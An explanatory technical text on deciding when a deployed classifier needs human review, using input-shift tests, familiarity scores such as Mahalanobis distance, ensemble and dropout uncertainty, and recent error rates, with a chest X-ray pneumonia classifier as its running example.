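# Using input shift, predictive uncertainty and recent errors to decide when a model needs human review

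## The review decision and its three signals

A predictive model is a program that learns from examples with known answers and then produces answers for new inputs. A classifier is a predictive model whose answers are categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. Organisations often deploy a classifier so that they can act on its predictions as they arrive, with a person stepping in only when there is a reason to. However, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), starts from the fact that a standard model returns a prediction for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong.

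A hospital might use a classifier to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Images that score above a threshold go to a radiologist at once, and the others wait in the routine queue. The developers chose the threshold using older images, to balance missed pneumonias against false alarms. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, whose images are a little sharper and differ in contrast from those in the training data. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a change can do damage that nobody notices. The classifier may still rank sick patients above healthy ones while its scores shift as a group, so that the old threshold no longer gives the intended balance of errors. If the scores fall, more patients with pneumonia wait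 in the queue. A software update to an existing scanner can have the same effect, and the classifier's manufacturer often has no control over either change.

### One case or the whole model

"Human review" can mean either of two decisions the hospital now faces. The first is whether a radiologist should read a particular patient's image now, whatever the score. Passing a single case to a person instead of acting on the model's prediction is called deferral. The second is whether staff should check the classifier as a whole, by collecting recent images with confirmed diagnoses and measuring how well it does on them. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) write that a hospital that suspects a problem with the model itself can re-evaluate it, retrain it, take it offline, retire it or replace it.

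Deferring a single case and checking the whole model can each be warranted without the other. An image from a patient with an unusual chest implant is a good candidate for deferral, but it gives almost no reason to doubt the classifier on other patients. If the new scanner lowers every score slightly, no single image stands out enough for anyone to defer it, yet the threshold is wrong for all of them. A deferral takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, whereas a check of the whole model requires a labelled sample, staff to analyse it and someone with the authority to act on the result. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that institutions specify beforehand which changes require revalidation and who can suspend use.

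Some changes warrant a check even without a statistical signal. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, which concerns the analysis of scanned tissue slides, calls for comprehensive revalidation after a major change such as a new scanner model. A smaller comparison is enough when a scanner is replaced with another of the same model. But patients, referral habits and software can all change without the hospital knowing, and it then depends on what it can measure.

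### What each signal draws on, and when

Three things are open to measurement: the inputs, the model's response to them, and the outcomes.

There are two ways to monitor inputs. A familiarity score measures how closely one input resembles the training data. An input is considered unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", if its score falls on the wrong side of a chosen threshold. An input-shift alert signals that a recent batch of inputs differs statistically from a reference batch. Neither method requires the correct answer, and the simplest versions of both don't use the model's prediction either.

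Predictive uncertainty is the model's estimate of how uncertain its prediction is. The simplest version uses softmax confidence, the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. If a classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.55 for pneumonia and 0.45 for no pneumonia, its softmax confidence is 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two classes.

The recent error rate is the share of wrong predictions among recently labelled cases. It is the only one of the three signals that requires the correct answer, so it is the last to become available.

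The choice of signal limits what a deferral rule can catch. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a separated rejector, which filters cases before they reach the model, using only the input, from a dependent rejector, which also uses the model's output. A separated rejector is simple to add to an existing system, but developers typically use it only for unfamiliar inputs. A dependent rejector can also catch cases where the model rates two answers as about equally likely. Neither can use the outcome of the current case, because there is no outcome yet.

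| Signal | What it draws on | When it is available | Decision it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity score | One input and the training data | At once | Deferral |
| Input-shift alert | A recent batch of inputs and a reference batch | When enough cases have come in | Check of the whole model |
| Predictive uncertainty | The model's response to one input | At once; averages need a batch | Deferral, and the whole model when averages move |
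| Recent error rate | Predictions and correct answers | When labels arrive | Check of the whole model |

The time needed to collect enough cases depends on the institution. Kore and colleagues point out that a large radiology provider may collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a smaller one may need months. Labels can take even longer. In breast cancer screening, the biopsy that confirms a malignancy comes after the classifier has analysed the image. A firm that predicts which customers will leave has to wait until the prediction period ends, often a month or a year later, to see who left.

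### What can change after deployment

Which signal responds depends on what has changed. X is the input (the image), and Y is the correct answer (whether the patient has pneumonia). P(X) is the distribution of images the hospital takes, P(Y) is the frequency of pneumonia among its patients, and P(Y|X) is the probability of pneumonia given a particular image.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The usual example is the new scanner, which changes how the images look but not the disease. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy and give changes of scanner a separate name, acquisition shift, because they change the measurement. A new scanner can also change P(Y|X). If it shows healthy tissue in the shade of grey that the old one produced for fluid, identical pixels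 now have a different meaning. Even if P(Y|X) stays the same, a model fitted to the old images is not guaranteed to be accurate on images unlike any in its training data.

An input-shift alert responds directly to covariate shift, and the familiarity scores of individual images may fall. Predictive uncertainty may or may not rise. The recent error rate rises only if the model gets worse.

Prevalence shift is a change in class frequencies, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, an influenza season brings more pneumonia, but each case looks as it would have in summer. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(Y|X) can also change when this happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a faint shadow appears on 60% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. A patient with the shadow has a 24%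 chance of pneumonia when 5% of patients have the disease, but a 60% chance when 20% do. A classifier that still reports 24% after the increase greatly underestimates the probability of pneumonia. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore calls for recalibration, which adjusts the output probabilities to the new frequencies.

Familiarity scores help little here, because each image may be of a familiar kind. A batch is more informative because the share of positive predictions rises and the mix of images changes with it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, therefore recommend comparing batches of model outputs to find changes in disease frequency, and batches of inputs to find changes in how a hospital acquires its images. They also warn against mixing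 up the remedies, since recalibrating for a new disease frequency when the cause is a new scanner can make the model worse.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a radiology department might adopts a new reporting standard under which a shadow it used to record as normal now counts as pneumonia. The scanner, patients and images have not changed, but a different set of the classifier's answers is now wrong. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. They see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labelling changed, and the data may need laborious relabelling. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, which includes covariate shift and prevalence shift. The narrow sense is more useful for monitoring because it identifies the one case in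 which two of the three signals, input shift and predictive uncertainty, can fail completely. If only P(Y|X) changes, the inputs are statistically the same as before and a fixed model returns the same outputs for them with the same uncertainty, so only labelled outcomes can reveal the change.

An event that changes the correct answers often changes the inputs too, so teams without labels use input monitoring as a stand-in. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a web shop that predicts which customers will leave. The shop runs a campaign aimed at young people, and the average age of its customers falls, but the rule the model learned still holds. Later a competitor runs a campaign, the shop's young customers visit different pages and start to leave, and the rule fails. Both events change the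 inputs, so an input monitor cannot separate the harmless event from the harmful one without labels or somebody who knows about the campaigns.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from ambiguity in the data and epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain the difference with two questions whose possible answers are both "head" or "tail". Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether the word *kichwa* means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

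A shadow on a chest X-ray that could be early pneumonia or an old scar produces aleatoric uncertainty, which thousands more similar training images would not resolve. An X-ray of a child produces epistemic uncertainty in a classifier trained on adults, and training images of children would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of uncertainty may not matter to somebody who has to decide immediately. It does matter when the decision can wait or go to somebody else. A radiologist may be no surer than the classifier about the shadow, so the sensible step is a further test. But a radiologist with experience of children can probably read the child's X-ray.

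The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what information one allows. Adding a blood test to the image removes some of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. The distinction also doesn't exactly match the reasons for deferral. Hendrickx and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, but their ambiguity rejection also covers models too simple for the true pattern. Hüllermeier and Waegeman would class that uncertainty as epistemic.

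### Coverage and selective risk

A hospital that defers some cases needs to know how well the classifier does on the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a classifier f paired with a selection function g. The system acts on the prediction for input x when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0. Coverage is the expected value of g(x), which is the share of cases handled automatically. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the classifier handles 800 of 1,000 X-rays and gets 24 of the 800 wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3%. A stricter selection rule lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the uncertainty estimate is informative. Neither figure measures accuracy on the other 200 X-rays, which depends on the radiologists.

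Both figures apply only to the population of cases on which they were measured. A selective risk of 3% on images from the old scanner does not guarantee the same risk on images from the new one. The hospital can calculate its new coverage from its records on the same day, since that requires no labels, but it needs diagnoses to measure the new selective risk. Coverage could therefore stay at 80% while selective risk tripled.

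### Why one signal is not enough

Suppose the hospital monitors only the inputs. The new scanner prints a small logo in the corner of each image, which triggers the input-shift alert even though the classifier performs as well as before. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three things such an alert may mean: that a change is detectable, that it affects information the classifier uses, or that it makes performance worse. The logo is detectable but has neither of the other effects. Meanwhile, an ordinary X-ray from the old scanner with an ambiguous shadow goes through without review because it resembles earlier images.

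If the hospital relies on predictive uncertainty alone, it will miss cases where the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose a faulty setting on the new scanner reverses black and white, and the classifier gives such an image a 0.98 probability of "no pneumonia". A rule that defers only uncertain cases would leave the patient in the queue. Low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input is therefore a warning sign.

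The recent error rate would eventually reveal both mistakes, but an overall average can hide a high error rate on the new scanner. During the changeover, the new scanner might take 100 of the month's 1,000 images. If the classifier's error rate is 3% on the old scanner and 12% on the new one, it makes 39 errors, or 3.9% overall, which is easy to mistake for chance variation. The diagnoses needed to calculate that rate may arrive weeks later, when the new scanner is already taking most of the hospital's X-rays.

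## Measuring whether inputs are familiar

The hospital can compute a familiarity score for a single X-ray or run a window test, which triggers the input-shift alert, on a recent batch. Either can use raw pixels, but most methods use features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its prediction. The choice affects the result because two images may differ little in their pixels but a lot in their features, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

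The three scores below use features from the last layer before the logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For one image, these features may be a list of 1,024 numbers, written φ(x) in the formulas.

### Three scores for one input

All three scores are distances, so a higher value means a less familiar image.

The Mahalanobis distance starts from the average features of each class in the training data, μ_c. It also uses a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. All classes share one Σ. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measure the distance to the nearest class average:

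D(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose the pneumonia classifier had only two features. Normal X-rays average (0, 0) and X-rays with pneumonia average (4, 4). Each feature has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For an image that differs from a class average by (a, b), the formula becomes (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36. An image at (1, 1) scores 1.1 against the normal average and 10 against the pneumonia average, so D is 1.1. An image at (1, −1) scores 10 and 27.8, so D is 10. Both images are the same straight-line distance from (0, 0), but the second image's features differ from the normal average in opposite directions, which rarely happens in the training data.

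The distance to the k-th nearest training example makes no assumption about the shape of a class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first divides each feature vector by its length, so that z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and then computes

r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training image. With k = 50, one odd training image close to the new X-ray is not enough to make it familiar. The price is that the hospital has to store the features of its training images and search them for every new case.

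The third score is a residual. Training features tend to vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and the residual is whatever part of a new image's features lies outside them:

R(x) = ‖h − PPᵀh‖, with h = φ(x) − u

The columns of P are the main directions, and u is an origin computed from the weights of the network's final layer. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) keeps 1,000 directions for networks with 2,048 features or more, and 512 for most smaller ones. *ViM* (2022), which introduced this version of the score, rescales the residual into an extra logit and uses that logit's softmax probability. An image then counts as unfamiliar when its residual is large compared with the evidence for any known class. Other variants compute a separate residual for each class.

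In the two-feature example, the origin is the overall average (2, 2), and the main direction is the diagonal on which both features are equal. The image at (1, 1) has a residual of 0 and the image at (1, −1) has a residual of 1.4, so the residual and the Mahalanobis distance both rank the second image as less familiar. However, an image at (10, 10) also has a residual of 0, although its Mahalanobis distance is 40. The residual alone does not detect an extreme value along a familiar direction.

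### Setting the threshold

Salehi and colleagues treat choosing the threshold as a separate problem from choosing the distance. The threshold is usually a quantile of the scores for familiar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the nearest-neighbour distances of n reference images and uses the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 1,000 reference X-rays and α = 0.05, that is the 950th smallest distance. If the same procedure gave a Mahalanobis threshold of 6.0 in the example above, the image at (1, 1) would pass and the image at (1, −1) would go to a radiologist.

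The reference images should be ones the network did not train on. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that networks often cluster their training images tightly around the class averages, but not new images of the same kind. A threshold set from training images would therefore flag too many ordinary X-rays.

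The quantile sets the number of false alarms. A hospital that takes 200 familiar X-rays a day will send about 10 of them to a radiologist unnecessarily. But the quantile can't be used to estimate how many unfamiliar images the score will catch, because it is computed only from familiar ones. Researchers measure that on separate test sets. A common measure, called the miss rate here, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

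The miss rate depends heavily on the network. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that this assumption fails in many networks because the length of the feature vector varies too much. Images with short feature vectors received low distances whether they were familiar or not. A plain black image, for example, activates the network only weakly and can pass as familiar.

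They fix this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance matrix and the distance. On one network, this cut the miss rate for NINCO, a test set of images from outside the training classes, from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the average miss rate over five test sets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 networks improved. In two of the three exceptions, the feature lengths were already well behaved.

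### Near and far shifts

It also matters how unfamiliar an image is. In a near shift, the new images resemble the training images but belong to new classes, such as a chest X-ray showing a disease absent from the training data. In a far shift, the images are unrelated to the training images, such as a photograph of a hand sent to the chest classifier by mistake. The table gives Müller and Hein's miss rates for one ImageNet network, ConvNeXtV2-B, and labels each test set near or far by the usual convention.

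| Test set | Shift | Softmax confidence | k-th neighbour | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 60.1% | 59.0% | 47.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| NINCO | Near | 41.4% | 40.9% | 26.9% | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| Texture | Far | 47.4% | 32.9% | 28.1% | 30.4% | 26.5% |
| OpenImages-O | Far | 24.6% | 16.5% | 7.9% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 8.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

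The best score misses about 1% of the iNaturalist images and almost half of SSB-hard. On two other networks, the same method missed about 62% of SSB-hard. The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty, since every score except the k-th neighbour distance missed more of Texture, a far shift, than of NINCO, a near one. Some of the errors also come from faults in the test sets. Müller and Hein report that most of these sets contain some images that actually show ImageNet classes, and that researchers have removed such images only from NINCO.

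Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace the two labels with a measurement. They use CLIP, a network trained on images and text together, to compute how far each test set lies from the training set, and then sort the test sets into near, mid and far groups. A test set's group depends on the training set. Photographed house numbers, for example, are a mid shift for classifiers trained on the small-image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but a far shift for one trained on TinyImageNet.

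They compared 22 scores on these groups and found that none was best in every setting. For a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores computed from the logits did best on near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, residuals and related scores were among the best at every distance. Removing the feature length improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network, but the adjusted score rarely reached the top group there. On ImageNet, it won most often, in 34% of cases. Müller and Hein's result therefore holds for large networks like theirs but may not carry over to small models.

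Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network from how its training features were arranged. Their shortlists worked well for a closely related convolutional network, but on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, they did about as well as random shortlists of the same size. For now, a hospital would have to compare scores on its own model, using the kinds of unfamiliar images it expects to see.

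### Detectors that merge several signals

Since the best score varies, a team might compute several and combine them. The SPECTRE-G2 detector in *Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) combines eight signals for each input. Two are Mahalanobis distances, one on features and one on the raw inputs. Others come from the logits, from the disagreement among five networks, and from a classifier trained to separate real data from random noise. The detector thus uses both familiarity and predictive uncertainty. For small tabular datasets, it adds a ninth signal that measures how poorly each variable is predicted by all the others.

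The signals have different scales, and some rise on unfamiliar inputs while others fall. Ray calibrates them as follows:

1. For each signal, find the 1st and 99th percentiles on familiar validation data. Rescale the signal so that these become 0 and 1, and cut off values below 0 or above 3.
2. Create synthetic outliers, partly by extrapolating beyond pairs of training examples and partly from random noise.
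3. Compare the signal's average on the synthetic outliers with its average on the validation data, and reverse the signal if it points the wrong way.
4. Rank the signals by how well they separate the two sets, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a signal ranks a random outlier above a random familiar input, and 0.5 is chance.
5. If the best signal has an AUROC of at least 0.72, use it alone. Otherwise average the best two.

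The final score thus depends on one or two signals, chosen using synthetic outliers that Ray created. If real unfamiliar inputs differ from these outliers, the procedure may keep the wrong signals. Ray acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the noise used to train one of the signals may not represent every kind of unfamiliar input.

SPECTRE-G2 had the highest average AUROC on 11 of 12 kinds of anomaly, but its lead was often very small. On a simulated grid world with a new type of object, it reached 0.982, against 0.980 for the Mahalanobis distance alone. On CIFAR-10 images with inverted brightness, it tied with a method based on softmax confidence at 0.73. The clearest gain was on blurred images, where it scored 0.82, against 0.80 for the next best method.

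Ray also removed one signal at a time on synthetic data. The average AUROC never fell by more than 0.002, though using only the best signal lowered it by 0.004. Ray takes the small drops from removing one signal as evidence that the signals complement each other. A simpler explanation is that the detector discards most of its signals, so removing one seldom changes the score. These results support trying more than one score, but they are weak evidence that all eight are worth computing.

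### Testing a window of inputs

A window test checks whether a recent batch and a reference batch could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the distribution had not changed. The team raises an input-shift alert when the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 0.05. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that a change is 99% certain, and it does not measure how large or harmful the change is.

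The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. If the feature is brightness, F(z) is the share of images in a batch that are no brighter than z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two batches:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of the old images and 65% of the new ones fall below some level, and no other level gives a larger gap, then Z is 0.25. With K features there are K tests, and each is another chance of a false alarm. To compensate, the Bonferroni correction raises the alert only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 / K, which is about 0.0016 for 32 features.

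Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole feature vectors. It uses a kernel κ, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average κ(old, old′) + average κ(new, new′) − 2 × average κ(old, new)

If the batches come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the team shuffles the images between the batches many times and calculates how often the shuffled batches give a result at least as large as the original.

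A third option is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The team trains it on half of the images and tests it on the other half. If the old and new batches are equal in size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it gets 60 of 100 test images right, the p-value is about 0.03, because random guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

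Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared these tests in an early and influential paper, *Failing Loudly* (2018). They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by, for example, adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the window size, from 10 to 10,000 images. They also compared ways of condensing the images before testing.

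The most successful method, also one of the simplest, ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs of the classifier already in use. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000, because it needs data to learn from. Despite the Bonferroni correction, testing features one by one worked about as well overall as maximum mean discrepancy. A hospital could therefore build a reasonable shift detector from outputs its classifier already produces.

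### Window size and repeated testing

Window size affects which changes a test can detect. For two batches of n images each, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 0.05 level requires a gap of roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.43 for 20 images, 0.19 for 100 and 0.02 for 10,000. The test would miss the brightness gap of 0.25 with 20 images but trigger an alert with 100. With 10,000, it would also trigger alerts for changes that may be too small to matter. A larger window also takes longer to fill, so the alert comes later.

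Repeated testing adds false alarms. A hospital that runs one test a day at the 0.05 level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. A stricter level reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes. The calculation becomes harder when each day's window overlaps with the one before, because the tests then share images. Rabanser and colleagues tested fixed batches and left monitoring over time, where neighbouring inputs are correlated, to later work.

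### Why the two levels can disagree

Suppose 5 images in a window of 1,000 show a kind of implant that is absent from the training data. A familiarity score may flag all five, but they can move the curve F(z) by at most 0.005, and an alert at this window size requires a gap of about 0.06. Rabanser and colleagues found the same difficulty even when they altered 10% of the images. Their best method detected the shift in only 25% of trials with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. They suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may suit such cases better.

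The opposite happens when a new scanner changes every image a little. Suppose it raises one normally distributed feature by a fifth of its standard deviation. The expected gap between the old and new curves is 0.08, so a window of 1,000 images will usually trigger an alert. Yet a Mahalanobis threshold on that feature, set to flag 5% of familiar images, would flag only about 5.5% of the new ones. Counting flagged images would not reliably reveal the change either, because 55 in 1,000 instead of 50 is well within ordinary variation.

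The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones partly links the levels. After an alert, the team can have a person label the images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the new batch. If the deployed model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. Rabanser and colleagues found that this method approximated accuracy on the new data well, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images.

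### What familiarity cannot show

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong prediction. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The window test detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Their tests even found a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in one set were slightly more slanted than in the other.

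A familiar input does not guarantee a correct prediction either. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for ordinary mistakes on familiar images, simple scores based on the class probabilities did better than the distances and residuals that had worked well on unfamiliar images. For this reason, some researchers argue that familiarity detectors measure the wrong thing.

A score can also miss a change that its features don't capture. For example, the features of a network trained to recognise objects may contain little information about colour casts. Ray added a strong red tint to the CIFAR-10 images of alternate classes and computed the signals from the features of a fixed network. SPECTRE-G2 reached an AUROC of only 0.54. About half of the test images had no tint, which partly explains the low score, but a detector that found every tinted image would still have scored about 0.75.

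Other changes do not affect the inputs at all. Ray also used census data, in which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. To simulate a changed relationship between education and income, Ray reversed the recorded answer for some people and left their other data alone. Every method scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Ray suggests that noise in the data or the weakness of the changes may be responsible. But results near chance are to be expected here, because this is concept drift in the narrow sense, where the relationship between inputs and answers changes but the inputs do not.

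## Ensemble and dropout uncertainty, and why it can be low on unfamiliar inputs

A familiarity score compares an X-ray with the training data. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout instead produce several predictions for the same X-ray and measure how much they differ. Large differences suggest that the training data is consistent with more than one answer. But the predictions can agree even when the X-ray is unlike anything in the training data.

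### Several predictions for one input

An ensemble consists of several models trained separately on the same task. For the pneumonia classifier, the steps are:

1. Give several copies of the network different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy on the same images, in a different random order.
3. Run the new X-ray through every copy and record the class probabilities.
4. Average the probabilities to get the prediction, and use the differences between the copies as the uncertainty estimate.

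Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on:

1. Train one network with dropout.
2. Run the X-ray through it with a random set of units switched off, and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat this many times with a new random set each time.
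4. Average the probabilities, and use their spread as the uncertainty estimate.

In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of ten networks. For dropout, they used 100 passes, and each unit had a 50% chance of being switched off. Training one network on ImageNet took them about 3 hours, and an ensemble took about 25. Dropout avoids most of that extra training time but has to run the network many times for every new case.

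The two methods also differ in how much their predictions can vary. All dropout passes start from the same trained weights, whereas separately trained networks often reach different solutions. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, use this difference to explain why the two methods can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

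H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one class has a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when both have a probability of 0.5. If p_m is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average of all M predictions, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members. Researchers treat it as aleatoric because it remains even when all members give the same probabilities. They treat the remaining term, I, as epistemic. It is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which measures how much learning which member was right would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. For dropout, each pass counts as a member.

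The table works through three X-rays with a ten-member ensemble.

| Members' probabilities of pneumonia | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Five 0.99, five 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| All 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |

The first X-ray could be the one with the ambiguous shadow from the earlier example, and the second could be the child's. On the child's X-ray, half of the members extrapolate from adult X-rays in one way and half in another. The average prediction is 0.50 for both X-rays, so the softmax confidence is the same, but the mutual information is higher for the child's because the members disagree.

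The third row could be an ordinary healthy chest, or an image with black and white reversed on which all ten members make the same mistake. The formula gives the same result for both because it uses only the members' predictions. For an unfamiliar image, the mean member entropy measures real ambiguity only if the members have learned how often images of that kind show pneumonia.

### Far from the training data

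Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common type of network, softmax confidence approaches 1 along almost any straight line away from the origin. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the network is affine, which means that its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

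f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row for each class. The proof follows an input x as it is multiplied by a growing number α:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(V_k x) + a_k. It changes at a constant rate, V_k x, as α grows.
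3. The class with the highest rate pulls away from the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. As the lead grows without limit, the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

The theorem applies to networks that use ReLU or a similar piecewise linear unit and have a linear output layer. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling are allowed. No region may have two identical rows in V, because the corresponding classes could then stay tied however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. "Almost any" direction excludes the rare ones in which two leading classes have the same rate.

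The theorem's most restrictive condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly cover X-rays. It is more relevant to a classifier that uses blood tests, because a value becomes 1,000 times larger if the laboratory starts to report it in micrograms instead of milligrams. The type of network also matters. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, keeps the logits within limits. Batch normalisation uses averages from the training data and does not limit the logits. Even with layer normalisation, a logit lead of 5 is enough for a confidence of 0.99.

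Adjusting the softmax output afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant. If the constant is 2, the classifier still reaches the same confidence, but at about twice the distance.

### Five members at growing distances

An ensemble can fail in the same way. Suppose five ReLU networks predict pneumonia from blood tests, and most patients in the training data lie within distance 1 of the origin. Along one direction, each member's logit for "no pneumonia" exceeds its logit for "pneumonia" by a gap of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 times the distance from the origin, with a different multiple for each member. With two classes, a member's probability of "no pneumonia" is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

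| Distance | Members' probabilities of "no pneumonia" | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.96 bits | 0.003 bits |
| 5 | 0.82 to 0.97 | 0.44 bits | 0.026 bits |
| 20 | All above 0.997 | 0.007 bits | 0.001 bits |

At distance 20, the ensemble is almost certain and its members hardly disagree, although no patient in the training data was anywhere near that distance. The mutual information rises with distance at first, then falls. A team that tested the ensemble only up to distance 5 could wrongly conclude that disagreement keeps growing as patients become less familiar.

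The members' logit gaps do move apart with distance. The difference between the largest and smallest grows from 0.4 at distance 1 to 8 at distance 20. But softmax turns gaps of 6 and 14 into nearly the same probability, so the members' outputs barely differ.

The result changes if the first member's gap has the opposite sign, for example −0.3 times the distance. At distance 20, that member gives "no pneumonia" a probability of 0.002, while the other four give it more than 0.999. The average is 0.80 and the total entropy is 0.72 bits, almost all of it mutual information. A threshold on mutual information would then send the patient to a doctor. The ensemble therefore detects the unfamiliar patient only if at least one member predicts a different class in that direction.

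Ulmer and Cinà proved a more general version for ensembles and dropout. They let a single input value grow without limit while the others stay the same, as in the laboratory example. Each network's probabilities then settle at fixed values. Softmax confidence, the variance between members, entropy and mutual information are all calculated from those probabilities, so they settle too, and moving the input even farther from the training data no longer changes them. Uncertainty can settle at a low level, as when all five members agreed, or at a high level, as when one member disagreed.

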